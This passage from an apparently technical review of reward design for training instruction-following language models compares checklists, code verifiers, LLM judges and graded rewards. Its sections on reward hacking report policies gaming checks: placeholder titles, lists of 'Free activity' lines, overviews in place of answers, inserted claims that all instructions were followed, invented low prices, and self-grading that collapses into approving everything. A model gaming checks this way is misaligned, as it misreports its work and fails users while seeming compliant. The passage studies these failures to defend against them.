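| Tram ride, 6 euros per person | 6 | 12 |
| Tile museum, 15 euros each | 15 | 30 |
| Boat trip, 75 euros each | 75 | 150 |
| Dinner with music, 80–110 euros for both | 80 | 80 to 110 |
| Walk to a viewpoint, free | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 176 | 272 to 302 |

The simple method calculates that the plan is 124 euros under the limit and passes it, although the plan could exceed the limit. Another shortcut is to add up every euro amount, but this counts everything twice if the plan ends with its total. A third is to read only the stated total, which fails to detect a mismatch between that total and the plan's prices.

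The last step compares the total with the limit. When prices are ranges, the code can track the lowest possible total, L, and the highest, U. The plan breaks the budget if L is above 300 and meets it if U is at most 300. Otherwise the result is undecided, as it is for the plan in the table. If a price is missing, U has no upper limit, so the code can't confirm that the plan meets the budget.

The developer still has to choose how to score undecided plans. If missing prices count as zero, the policy can earn the budget reward by leaving out the highest prices. Counting undecided plans as failures encourages the policy to state one firm price for each activity. This rule suits the Lisbon request but would be too strict for a user who asked only for a rough estimate.

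### Conventions, bugs and false prices

Even a word count depends on a convention. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, split the complete output at spaces and line breaks and count the pieces. Under this rule, a hyphenated compound counts as one word, words in headings are included, and a dash that opens a bullet point counts as a word. A user who counts only the words of the answer could get a different total.

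The same study found that rewording a count without changing its meaning affects how often models comply, even when the checking code stays the same. Across 11 models, 49.5% of answers had the right length when the instruction was "Answer using exactly N words", but only 28.9% did when it was "Avoid using any number of words other than N". A policy's success rate under one training template may therefore overstate how well it follows the same limit when users phrase it in their own words.

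Checking code also has ordinary bugs. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes an audit of its own checking programs. Claude Opus 4.6 re-examined samples of responses that had narrowly failed a check, and the researchers confirmed the discrepancies by hand. One function took the first marked answer in a response instead of the last, so when a model quoted the instruction before answering, the code graded the quotation. This bug affected at least 7,581 scores. The function that split text into sentences mishandled tables and structured data. The audit sampled only failures, so it could not find responses that the code had wrongly passed.

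Even a bug-free check tests only the text. If a plan lists a boat trip at 20 euros that really costs 75, the code adds 20 and correctly totals the listed prices. Verifying those prices would require a current price list or a search. Lee and colleagues make a similar distinction in their benchmark between "numeric" constraints, which concern explicit counts and limits, and "factuality", which concerns whether claims are correct.

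The difference matters in training because the policy can probably invent a low price more easily than it can find a cheaper activity, and a reward that depends only on stated prices gives both the same score.

### Letting the judge write the code

Responses to the same request can differ in layout. If a request asks for ten titles of eight words each, for example, one response may put the titles in bold and another in quotation marks. In *ScopeIF*, Wen and colleagues handle this by having the judge read the request, the constraint and the response, then write a short Python program suited to that response's layout. An interpreter runs the program, and the judge uses the output to record the allowed range and the measured value for each item.

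The table compares this method with three alternatives by the percentage of verdicts that agree with the human labels on the 5,350 labelled constraints. In the first alternative, the judge uses no code. In the second, the judge writes a program that takes the whole response and returns the verdict by itself. In the third, the judge uses a program that it wrote without seeing the response.

| Judge model | Judge alone | Program alone | Judge with a program written in advance | Judge with a program for this response |
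|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.0 | 79.9 | 86.4 | 88.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 86.7 | 84.1 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.3 | 86.0 | 92.2 | 93.5 |

The programs alone were 2.1 to 6.3 points less accurate than the judges alone. Code rarely miscounts, so most of these errors probably come from finding the wrong items or misreading the constraint. The programs were also machine-written and untested. A tested program for a fixed layout, such as a numbered list with one price per line, should do better.

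Combining the judge with code worked best for all three models, but the benefit over the judge alone shrank from 6.1 points for the weakest model to 1.2 for the strongest. The best combination still got 6.5% of verdicts wrong. At that rate, if errors were independent, all five verdicts on a five-constraint response would be right about 71% of the time.

The method is also expensive. In the training runs, 24 of the 32 GPUs served the judge and only eight trained the policy.

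### Rewarding near misses

A program can measure how far a response is from meeting a constraint, which a yes/no verdict leaves out. A plan with six activities and a plan with twelve both break "exactly five", but the first is much closer. *ScopeIF* turns this distance into a graded reward.

Let d be the distance between the measured value and the nearest allowed value, and let s be a scale that depends on the constraint. The graded reward is

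$$r = e^{-\alpha d/s}, \qquad \alpha = 3$$

If the allowed range has an upper limit, s is the midpoint of the range, with any negative or missing lower limit set to zero. If the range has only a lower limit, s is that limit. In both cases s is at least 1.

For "exactly five activities", s is 5. Six activities give d = 1 and a reward of e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. Seven give a reward of 0.30, and ten give 0.05. *ScopeIF* has no category for sums of prices, but the formula works for them too. For "at most 300 euros", s is the midpoint, 150, so a plan that costs 340 euros has d = 40 and gets a reward of e^(−0.8), or about 0.45.

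When a constraint applies to several parts of the response, such as a word limit on each activity's description, the graded reward is the geometric mean of the parts' values. One very bad part therefore lowers the reward more than it would in an ordinary average.

Averaging these graded rewards with the rewards for constraints that the response meets could score a response that breaks two constraints as high as one that breaks only one, or higher. In the running example, Response A has six activities and costs 340 euros but meets the other three constraints, so its average would be (3 + 0.55 + 0.45)/5, or 0.80. Response B fails only on tone. If a broken tone constraint earns nothing, B also scores 0.80. If A cost 320 euros, it would score 0.84, more than B.

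Wen and colleagues prevent this by letting all the broken constraints together contribute less than one full constraint. For n constraints, of which the response meets m, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\left(m + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F} g_i\right)$$

F is the set of broken constraints, and g_i is the graded reward for constraint i. If the response breaks nothing, the second term is zero. Each g_i for a broken constraint is below 1, so their average is too, and

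$$\frac{m}{n} \le R < \frac{m+1}{n}$$

A response that meets more of a prompt's constraints therefore always scores higher, even if the other response misses only narrowly. Response A now gets (3 + 0.50)/5, or 0.70, and stays below B. A plan that has six activities but meets every other constraint gets (4 + 0.55)/5, or 0.91. It would get 0.80 if the broken constraint earned nothing, and 1 if it met every constraint.

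The rule gives priority to the number of constraints a response meets, regardless of their importance. A plan that costs 3,000 euros and meets the other four constraints still scores at least 0.80, so meeting some constraints can make up for failing another as much as in any equal-weight average. Meeting the last constraint can also add very little to the score. If a request asks for exactly 500 words, a response with 501 words that meets the four other constraints scores about 0.999. GRPO would magnify this difference if the rest of the group scored almost the same, but not if other responses' scores differed by much more.

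### Results of training with ScopeIF

Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on about 17,000 synthetic instructions, each with one to twelve constraints. They used the same instructions and verification method for several rewards. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the trained policy met every constraint, both on the team's own test and on IFBench, a benchmark by Pyatkin and colleagues with less familiar constraints. The average also covers IFEval and a fourth benchmark, and it includes scores for single constraints.

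| Reward | 4B, own test | 4B, IFBench | 4B, average | 8B, own test | 8B, IFBench | 8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5.2 | 29.7 | 40.6 | 7.2 | 31.0 | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 10.5 | 47.7 | 47.3 | 14.2 | 45.7 | 49.4 |
| Share of constraints met | 12.8 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 17.7 | 51.0 | 53.3 |
| Graded rewards, plain average | 14.1 | 48.0 | 51.6 | 16.0 | 50.3 | 53.5 |
| ScopeIF | 15.3 | 49.7 | 52.8 | 19.6 | 53.7 | 55.2 |

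Most of the improvement comes from training on verified constraints rather than from the ScopeIF reward in particular. Rewarding the share of constraints met raised the average by 9.4 points for the smaller model and 11.1 for the larger one, and the ScopeIF reward added another 2.8 and 1.9. The extra gain is plausible because graded rewards produce fewer ties within a group, and GRPO learns nothing from ties. But each result is reported as one number without an error range. The average also includes IFEval, which the researchers used to choose which version of each policy to keep. The IFBench results are therefore better evidence, and they show a similar advantage.

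Constraints that prescribe an exact value remained harder to meet than those that set only a minimum or maximum. Before training with ScopeIF, Qwen3-4B met 26.8% of the exact constraints and 56.7% of the others. After training, it met 47.2% and 72.9%, respectively. "Exactly five activities" is an exact constraint, and the budget is a maximum.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) likewise lists total word count and words per sentence among the constraints that responses in its benchmark broke most often. But the researchers altered instructions to produce violations, so these frequencies partly reflect how they built the benchmark.

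Scores on three tests of mathematics and general knowledge changed by between −1.0 and +0.5 points after ScopeIF training. These tests would show a loss of general ability, but they don't measure whether a plan with exactly five activities is worth following.

### Passing the check without serving the request

If code alone decided the reward, a policy could answer the Lisbon request with five lines that each read "Free activity". This list would satisfy all three countable constraints, because it has the right number of items, costs nothing and includes a free activity, but it would not help the user.

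*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exploit. A user asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, and the code looks for text between such brackets. The policy can pass by returning the placeholder word "title" in the brackets instead of writing an actual title. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

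One countermeasure is to have an LLM judge the constraints that code can't check. VerIF (Peng et al., 2025) uses code for "hard" constraints such as length and an LLM judge for "soft" ones such as style, while RLCF averages program and judge scores. For evaluation, *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) similarly uses code to check formatting, vocabulary and syntax, and GPT-4o-mini, whose agreement with human annotators was 0.82, to check meaning.

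In Wen and colleagues' comparison of training frameworks, VerIF raised the average score on the four benchmarks from 40.6 to 47.1 for Qwen3-4B and from 42.2 to 46.9 for Qwen3-8B. Both results are below ScopeIF's, but the frameworks used different training instructions, so the comparison doesn't show which method of checking is better.

IFDecorator also combines code with a judge, and a response must pass every check. Guo and colleagues argue that a policy under strong training pressure can still get around these checks, because each covers only part of what the user wants. They therefore add IntentCheck, in which a judge works out the purpose of the instruction and decides whether the response fulfils it. IntentCheck works as a gate, since the reward is 1 only if the response passes it and all the other checks. It should reject the list of five "Free activity" lines if the judge recognises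 that the list is useless.

An all-or-nothing reward like this often gives every response in a group the same score. Guo and colleagues reduce this problem by selecting instructions of suitable difficulty. A language model adds constraints to an instruction, another model attempts it several times, and they keep the instruction for training only if the pass rate falls within a chosen range. This produced 3,625 training examples.

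To measure reward hacking, the team wrote separate trap instructions that invite known shortcuts. They looked for four patterns: copied placeholders, list entries without content, repetition to reach a required count, and copied section markers. The hacking rate is the share of trap instructions on which a response shows at least one of these patterns. The traps aren't used to compute the reward, so training doesn't teach the policy to avoid these traps specifically.

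IntentCheck lowered this rate from 14.53% to 7.60%, but the policy still took a known shortcut on about one trap in 13. The rate is weak evidence about how the policy handles ordinary requests, which are not designed to invite shortcuts. It also leaves out any exploit that doesn't match the four patterns, so a policy that switched to a new shortcut would appear to have improved.

Instruction following improved as well. With the full method, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct met every constraint on 87.4% of IFEval prompts, up from 79.5%, and its average over 12 tests of general ability hardly changed. These results reflect the combined effects of the selected instructions, the training and IntentCheck.

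According to Guo and colleagues, earlier projects dealt with the problem less directly. In Tülu 3, an open set of training methods from 2024, training stopped when general ability began to fall. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin and colleagues mixed the program's reward with the score of a preference-trained reward model. Guo and colleagues object that both approaches trade instruction following against general quality without removing the shortcut. IntentCheck targets the shortcut more directly but relies on another judge's verdict, which can also be wrong.

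A policy can also learn the constraints in its training data without getting much better at others. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test this, using checkable constraints that models had not seen before. Wen and colleagues report in *ScopeIF* that Gemini 2.5 Pro met every constraint on 90.0% of IFEval prompts but only 40.0% of IFBench prompts, and GPT-4.1 fell from 87.8% to 36.7%. The IFBench constraints are also harder, since many apply to particular parts of a response, so unfamiliarity explains only some of the gap.

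## Training experiments that change where the reward comes from

Researchers have to train the same policy with a checklist and with a preference-trained reward model to compare the two as sources of reward. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), with two preference-trained reward models and two ways of using an LLM judge without a request-specific checklist. Every run started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight assistant, and used prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.

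### How RLCF turns a checklist into training pairs

RLCF builds each checklist from the ways responses fail. Four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters answer the request, producing responses of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads them, writes yes/no questions that cover the possible failures, and gives each question an importance weight from 0 to 100. Viswanathan and colleagues produced checklists for 130,000 requests this way.

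The policy then writes two responses to each request. The 72-billion-parameter model, now acting as the judge, scores each response on each item from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the average is the judge's score J_k for item k. If code can test the item exactly, a program also returns V_k, which is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The item score and the total are

$$s_k = \begin{cases} (J_k + V_k)/2 & \text{if there is a program} \\ J_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad S = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

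Viswanathan and colleagues keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item. They label the response with the higher total in each pair as chosen, then train the policy on these pairs with DPO.

Averaging the program's verdict with the judge's score reduces the penalty for breaking a counted constraint. If one plan has six activities instead of five and another has the correct five, the program gives them 0 and 100. If the judge gives both plans 90 on that item, their averages are 45 and 95, so the second plan leads by 50 points. But if the judge gives the first plan 95 for tone and the second 20, the first plan leads by 75 points on tone. With equal weights and no other differences, the plan with six activities becomes the chosen response. If only the program's verdict had counted on the first item, the second plan would have led by 100 points there and won overall. The filter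 would probably keep this pair because the plans differ so much on single items, and DPO would then train the policy towards the violation.

The scores are averaged because a language model writes the programs, and they can be wrong. In one published example, the request is to translate a greeting into Spanish, and the program passes a garbled response that mixes several scripts. The judge gives that response 0, so averaging lowers its reward.

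Most items don't get a program because the instructions for writing code restrict it to syntax and format, and the model is told to leave an item to the judge if it has any doubt. In one example from those instructions, "two mid-term exams and a final exam" is left to the judge because a response can describe the exams in many ways. The activity count and the budget in the Lisbon request would probably go to the judge for the same reason. This is a weakness, since Qwen-2.5-72B caught only about 17% of violations in IF-RewardBench. However, RLCF doesn't need a correct yes/no verdict, because an average of 25 scores can reveal when the judge is slightly less confident about the response that breaks a constraint.

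The scoring instructions also don't fully separate an item from the rest of the response. They reserve a score of 100 for a response that "expertly balances all relevant aspects of the instruction", but one of their examples gets 100 for factual detail even though it lacks the requested humor. A judge could reasonably follow either the rule or the example, so each item's score may partly reflect the response's general appeal.

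### Results for the same policy

The two reward models are Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which gives a single score, and ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model that combines ratings of several fixed qualities. The overall judge is the same 72-billion-parameter model, with nearly the same prompt but no checklist, and 25 scores per response. UltraFeedback uses the same model to rate four fixed qualities (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty) and averages the ratings.

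Three of the benchmarks test whether responses meet constraints. IFEval measures the share of prompts for which a program finds that the response meets every constraint. FollowBench measures the share of requests for which the response meets every constraint, and InFoBench measures the share of individual requirements met. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more general requests and measure how often the policy's responses win against GPT-4's. All figures are percentages.

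| Source of the preference labels | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 75.0 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| RLCF | 72.6 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 75.8 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 73.8 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Overall judge | 68.9 | 73.0 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
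| UltraFeedback | 69.1 | 71.5 | – | 80.0 | 52.8 | 33.7 |

The table omits UltraFeedback's result on FollowBench because the published average of 72.6 doesn't match the five figures it is based on, three of which are identical to the overall judge's.

The abstract describes RLCF as the only method that improved performance on every benchmark, which is true of the benchmark averages. On strict IFEval, though, the gain is only 0.1 points, about one prompt out of 541. RLCF beats the other rewards there because they lowered the score by 2.3 to 4.5 points.

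Much of Skywork's loss on IFEval depends on how the test treats surrounding text and markup. Under the loose version, the policy trained with Skywork did slightly better than the starting model. It had apparently learned to add text or markup that fails the strict check but that the loose version removes before checking. A program reading the output would still fail on such a response, though a human reader might not mind.

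Skywork was the better source of preferences on general requests. It led RLCF by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, or by 4.4 points after correcting for response length. Based on these results, a developer who chose Skywork over RLCF would give up some adherence to constraints in return for responses that a judge likes better overall.

The average doesn't show how results differ across FollowBench's five difficulty levels, which run from one constraint to five. With Skywork, the share of fully compliant responses fell from 87.4% to 79.6% on requests with one constraint, but rose from 54.4% to 56.5% on requests with five. If the main problem were that a single score can't represent many requirements, one would expect the decline to occur on requests with five constraints rather than one. RLCF's results do fit that explanation, with a gain of 1.2 points at the first level and 7.4 at the fifth.

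### Which constraints improved

Viswanathan and colleagues also broke down the FollowBench results by type of constraint. Content constraints narrow what an answer may cover, for example by requiring an answer about interest rates to also consider inflation. The last two rows show RLCF with only one of its two grading methods.

| Source of the preference labels | Format | Style | Situation | Content |
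|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 60.0 |
| Skywork | 62.7 | 88.0 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| ArmoRM | 62.0 | 89.3 | 71.8 | 58.4 |
| RLCF | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 66.4 |
| RLCF, judge only | 68.7 | 91.3 | 80.0 | 55.2 |
| RLCF, programs only | 62.7 | 90.7 | 81.8 | 59.2 |

RLCF's largest gain was on content constraints, while the two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, made the policy worse at them. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that a checklist teaches the policy to attend to the whole request, whereas other rewards let it neglect some parts. Both reward models did improve the policy on format constraints, so a preference-trained score evidently reflects some explicit requirements.

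The ablations are harder to explain. Removing the programs, which mostly check format, raised the result on format constraints by 4.7 points and lowered the result on content constraints by 11.2. Some of this is probably noise. All the content figures are multiples of 0.8, as they would be with 125 test requests, and if that is the number, RLCF's gain of 6.4 points amounts to eight requests. The breakdown has no separate category for counts or sums, so it doesn't show whether RLCF would help with requirements such as five activities or a 300-euro limit.

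Program checks didn't help when the team started from the Qwen2.5-7B base model, which had no instruction training. RLCF raised the FollowBench score from 38.8% to 51.7% with the programs and to 55.3% without them. The version without programs also scored higher on Arena-Hard, at 23.1% compared with 19.4%. Imitating WildChat responses worked better than either version on FollowBench, at 55.8%.

### A better teacher with a lower benchmark score

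RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, tests whether a scorer prefers the response labeled as better. Skywork scored 89.9% on difficult chat, 93.0% on safety and 98.1% on reasoning. The RLCF checklist scores reached 80.7%, 71.4% and 88.5% respectively, beating ArmoRM only on difficult chat. The team wrote the checklists for this test without looking at sample responses, so these checklists may have been worse than those used in training.

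A scorer can therefore agree less often with preference labels and still be more useful for training on constraints. The labels reflect many qualities besides compliance, and a policy may learn more from pairs that differ clearly on one requirement than from pairs in which one response is slightly more pleasant. The results in the same table are also a reason not to use checklists for everything. A checklist drawn from a harmful request may contain nothing that penalises an answer for fulfilling it, and Viswanathan and colleagues say that RLCF is no substitute for safety training.

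### Where the checklist comes from

The candidate responses mattered. The team also tried asking the 72-billion-parameter model to write a checklist directly from the request instead. Training with these lists lowered strict IFEval accuracy to 69.5%, below the starting model, and gave 72.8% on FollowBench instead of 75.3%. The InFoBench result was about the same, at 84.3%. With the weaker lists, item-by-item grading lost its strict IFEval advantage over ArmoRM and most of its gain on FollowBench.

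In a manual review of 50 requests, 90% of the lists written from sample responses kept to one requirement per item, compared with 68% of the direct ones. The lists written from samples also scored higher on coverage in that review, 82% to 74%, but they scored lower when GPT-4o graded lists for 500 requests, 64.8% to 69.2%.

In early versions of RLCF, the policy also learned to take a shortcut, sometimes writing a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. For the Lisbon request, such an overview might promise five delightful activities, one of them free, for under 300 euros, without planning any of them. A judge that checks only superficially could mark every checklist item as met.

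Viswanathan and colleagues added a universal criterion to every checklist, with the full weight of 100. It asks whether the response addresses the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and whether its tone suits the context. Combining several requirements in one item breaks the team's own rule for checklists. The criterion is part of the same weighted average as the other items rather than a gate, and the ablations don't isolate its effect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead uses a formula to penalize excess length, subtracting up to 0.5 from the training reward as a response grows from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens.

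### How fair the comparison is

RLCF used a judge with 72 billion parameters, while Skywork had 27 billion and ArmoRM had 8 billion. The difference in size could explain part of RLCF's lead over those two reward models, but not its lead over the overall judge, which is the same 72-billion-parameter model. A strong teacher isn't enough by itself either, because strict IFEval accuracy fell to 64.1% and the FollowBench result to 69.9% when the team trained the policy to imitate the larger model's own responses.

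The overall judge is therefore the best control, and RLCF beat it by 5.0 points on FollowBench and 8.0 on InFoBench. This may be partly because overall ratings hide differences between responses. In the Spanish example, the overall judge gave 100 to both the correct translation and the garbled one, while the checklist judge gave them 95.2 and 0. Skywork also ranked that pair correctly.

Even this control doesn't isolate the checklist's format. RLCF draws 25 scores for every item, so a response graded on five items gets 125 scores, versus 25 from the overall judge. RLCF also uses information from the sample responses that the overall judge isn't given. Grading took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, compared with about three hours to train each policy. Drawing five scores per item instead of 25 cut grading time to 40 hours with similar results on IFEval and InFoBench, but the gains on FollowBench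 became less consistent, with marked drops on content and situation constraints.

The rule for selecting pairs seems to matter less. When the team discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs, selecting by the largest gap on one item gave almost the same results as selecting by the gap in the total score. Discarding 90% hurt performance under both rules.

Each result is a single figure without an error range, and the team notes moderate variance between trained models on IFEval. All the training was offline, so the policy could not adapt new responses to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The published conference version, by Viswanathan and colleagues, also reports gains for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct when trained on pairs of responses written by other models, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to Qwen policies. However, the reward models in the comparison date from 2024, and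 later ones such as Skywork-Reward-V2 might be stronger.

### The same judge with and without a checklist

Dash and colleagues tested checklists in online training by using GRPO to train Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, on 56,339 prompts. The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists in advance, most with five to eight items. In one condition, a judge answered yes or no for each item, and the reward was the share of items met. In the other, the same judge gave a single yes/no verdict on the whole response. For reference, a third run used rewards from exact program checks. All the constraints belong to types that IFEval also tests, so the experiment tests familiar constraints.

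| Reward | IFEval, GPT-OSS-20B as judge | IFEval, GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 84.20 | 85.00 |
| One overall verdict | 80.80 | 85.58 |

The starting policy scored 73.89, and training with program checks raised this to 88.92. With the smaller judge, using a checklist was 3.4 points better than not using one, but with the larger judge it was 0.58 points worse. This limits how far one can generalise from RLCF, because the checklist helped only with the weaker judge.

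The checklist helped the smaller judge mainly by making it accept good responses more reliably. Separate verdicts only slightly improved that judge's detection of violations and hardly improved the larger judge's detection at all. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly passed 29.1% of flawed responses and missed 28.8% of single violations.

A rough calculation shows why the checklist can still give a better training signal than the overall verdict. For the smaller judge, a violation lowers the chance of an overall pass from 47.7% to 33.8%, so the expected reward falls by 0.14. The same judge accepts 87.3% of met items and 28.3% of broken ones, so breaking one item on a five-item checklist lowers the expected reward by slightly less, (0.873 − 0.283)/5, or 0.12. But the overall verdict is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.49, while the average of five item verdicts has a standard deviation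 of only about 0.16 if the judge's errors are independent. The drop is therefore about three quarters of a standard deviation with the checklist and less than a third of one with the overall verdict. For the larger judge, the ratios are about 0.7 and 0.55, so the checklist's advantage is much smaller.

These ratios still favour the checklist for the larger judge, although training slightly favoured the overall verdict. One reason may be that Dash and colleagues measured item accuracy on the true constraints, while training used generated checklists. They also note that some of the overall judge's apparent errors are sensible objections. For example, a response to a request for two science fiction books can pass a program that counts list items even if the judge classifies the books as another genre. Rejecting that response counts as an error against the program's label, but it may be useful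 feedback for the policy.

The experiment uses one base model, and for each setting the team reports the best run from a range of learning rates. It has no preference-trained reward model, so it doesn't repeat RLCF's main comparison. With the larger judge, the checklist also scored higher on two mathematics tests (90.20% to 88.00% and 40.00% to 39.17%), although the training prompts contained no mathematics. Catching broken constraints can't easily explain these higher scores.

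### Better lists and better judges

In a shorter set of runs, Dash and colleagues varied the checklist source and the judge separately. In the last row, the judge received the dataset's actual constraints instead of a generated list. The figures are IFEval scores after 200 training steps.

| Source of the checklist | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The policy before training | 75.07 | 80.97 |
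| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.41 | 84.00 |
| The true constraints | 85.90 | 86.58 |

Program checks reached 87.20 at the same point. Replacing the DeepSeek-R1 checklists with the true constraints added 3.5 points for the smaller judge and 2.6 for the larger one. Switching to exact checking then added another 1.3 and 0.6 points. For these constraints, then, faults in the checklist lowered the score more than faults in the verdicts.

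This is surprising because the judges miss more than a quarter of violations. But random misses average out over thousands of responses, since a compliant response still scores higher on average than one that breaks a constraint. A judge that always missed the same kind of violation would do more damage, because the policy would get no reward for correcting it. The small remaining gap suggests that most misses in this setting were not systematic, but the test did not include budgets or other sums.

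A judge that is too weak provides no useful reward, even with a good checklist. When a fixed copy of the starting policy graded the DeepSeek-R1 items, the trained policy scored 73.83, no better than before training.

Letting the policy grade itself while it trains is riskier. The same parameters produce both the response and its grade, so training can raise the reward by making the grading more lenient, and using a checklist does not prevent this. In a run without safeguards, the policy's IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 by step 400. Dash and colleagues call this failure always-yes collapse because the model ends up approving almost every item.

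They prevented the collapse by also training the model as a judge. It learned from items with known labels and from its own recent responses, and a penalty discouraged "yes" votes on responses that had failed overall. With known labels alone and three votes per item, the score after 100 steps was 75.56. Adding the recent responses raised it to 76.27, and eight votes per item raised it to 77.02. These gains are much smaller than those with an external judge, though the runs were shorter.

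### Other experiments from 2026

*Skill-RM* (2026) also compares several rewards on one policy, a version of Tülu 3 that had not yet had reinforcement learning. Its judge splits the request into single constraints, checks firm requirements before style, and uses the share of constraints met as the base reward. In one ablation, the judge compared each new response with a fixed response from the starting policy. Skill-RM-style rewards did better than direct judging or tool checks alone, and how the judge received the check results also made a difference. The advantage of these rewards agrees with RLCF's advantage over the overall judge, but it is not evidence about preference-trained scores.

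Several other projects train with item-by-item rewards and measure progress from the starting policy. In *Autorubric*, training Qwen3-4B-Instruct raised the average checklist score from 0.756 to 0.795 on the prompts used to choose the final version. Strict IFEval results were no worse for eight of nine instruction types. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes a similar reward for Qwen3-4B on about 900 tasks, each with 10 to 40 criteria written by experts. Every criterion is required, but the reward is the share met, so failing one of 40 lowers the reward by only 2.5 percentage points.

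*CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended checklist rewards to agents that use software tools over several turns of conversation. GPT-5 wrote a checklist for each turn from an existing dialogue. In one dialogue, the payments on a van exceed the user's 500-dollar target. One checklist item checks whether the assistant proposes cheaper options instead of going ahead with a caption. This item carries a fifth of the turn's weight and is marked as strict, so the conversation continues only if the assistant meets it. An agent that fails it can therefore lose more than the item's share of the points, because it may never reach the later turns.

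After a first round of supervised training, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on 8,000 dialogues with these checklist rewards outperformed one trained to imitate the same dialogues. It scored 26.76% versus 18.36% on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service tasks, and 68.20 versus 55.32 on ToolSandbox. It also scored higher on ToolSandbox than its judge, a 30-billion-parameter model that scored 65.24. The results include no policy trained with a reward model or an overall judge, so they show that checklist rewards can work for tool use, but not that they work better than other rewards.

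Zhang and colleagues also tested whether to reward each step of the dialogue for the items it helped to satisfy, reward each turn, or give the whole dialogue a single reward. Training with rewards for each step progressed fastest at first but collapsed earliest. Training with a single reward for the dialogue was slower and more stable. They attribute this to noise in the judge's verdicts, which enters the updates more often when every step has its own reward. GRPO's normalisation can also magnify that noise.

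## Training experiments that change how criteria are combined

A developer who has a checklist and a judge still has to choose a rule for combining the verdicts. Most experiments that change this rule also change the judge or the kind of verdict it gives, and some of the results conflict.

### Strict and partial rewards on long checklists

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared three rules for combining criteria while training Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. One copy of the model, fine-tuned on expert-written criteria, produced the checklists. Another copy learned to judge responses by training on human verdicts on single criteria, which raised its agreement with people (F1) from 0.515 to 0.728.

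The three rewards were all-or-nothing, the share of criteria met, and an equal mix of the two. A Lisbon plan that meets four of the five requirements would get 0, 0.8 and 0.4 respectively. The equal mix is the rule *Soft-SVeRL* uses with a factor of 0.5.

The table gives the percentage of benchmark prompts on which the policy met every criterion, as judged by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The 1,645 prompts average six to ten criteria each, depending on the category.

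| Reward | Single requests | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompts | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Equal mix | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The all-or-nothing reward had the best average. The published figures also suggest that stricter rewards produce better policies, but this pattern depends on an incorrect average for the equal mix. The published average, 55.7, repeats the first of the mix's three scores, which actually average 52.8. With the corrected figure, the mix does slightly worse than the reward based on the share of criteria met.

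The row for the share of criteria met is also odd. On single requests, the policy scored 10.9 points below the model it started from, while on instructions from earlier turns it beat the all-or-nothing policy by 8 points. Everywhere else in the paper's results, models do better on single requests than on instructions from earlier turns, so the row's two scores may be swapped, which wouldn't affect the average.

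He et al. suggest two reasons for the result. The strict reward matches the benchmark, which gives no credit for partial success, and rewarding the share of criteria met may add more noise from the judge. The second reason is doubtful, since averaging several verdicts usually reduces the effect of independent errors.

A precaution against reward hacking may also have worked better under the strict rule. In early runs, the policy added claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge accepted them. The team therefore added two criteria to every checklist, one against such self-evaluation and one against cut-off responses. Failing either one makes the reward zero under the all-or-nothing rule, but lowers it by only 0.1 when the reward is the share of criteria met and the list has eight other items. The team describes the effect of the two criteria only through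 examples, so it is unclear how much they contribute to the gap between the two rules.

### Averages that trained better

Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, got the opposite result with a smaller policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The reward in their own method is an average over constraints. A program checks the constraints that code can verify, and a small model estimates the probability that the response meets each of the others. They trained this small model on the same kind of before-and-after pairs as the one in *Beyond the Trade-off*, a paper by some of the same researchers.

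The table compares this reward with three others. Kendall's correlation measures how closely each reward agrees with human rankings of responses to five-constraint instructions. The other columns give the percentage of benchmark prompts on which the trained policy met every constraint.

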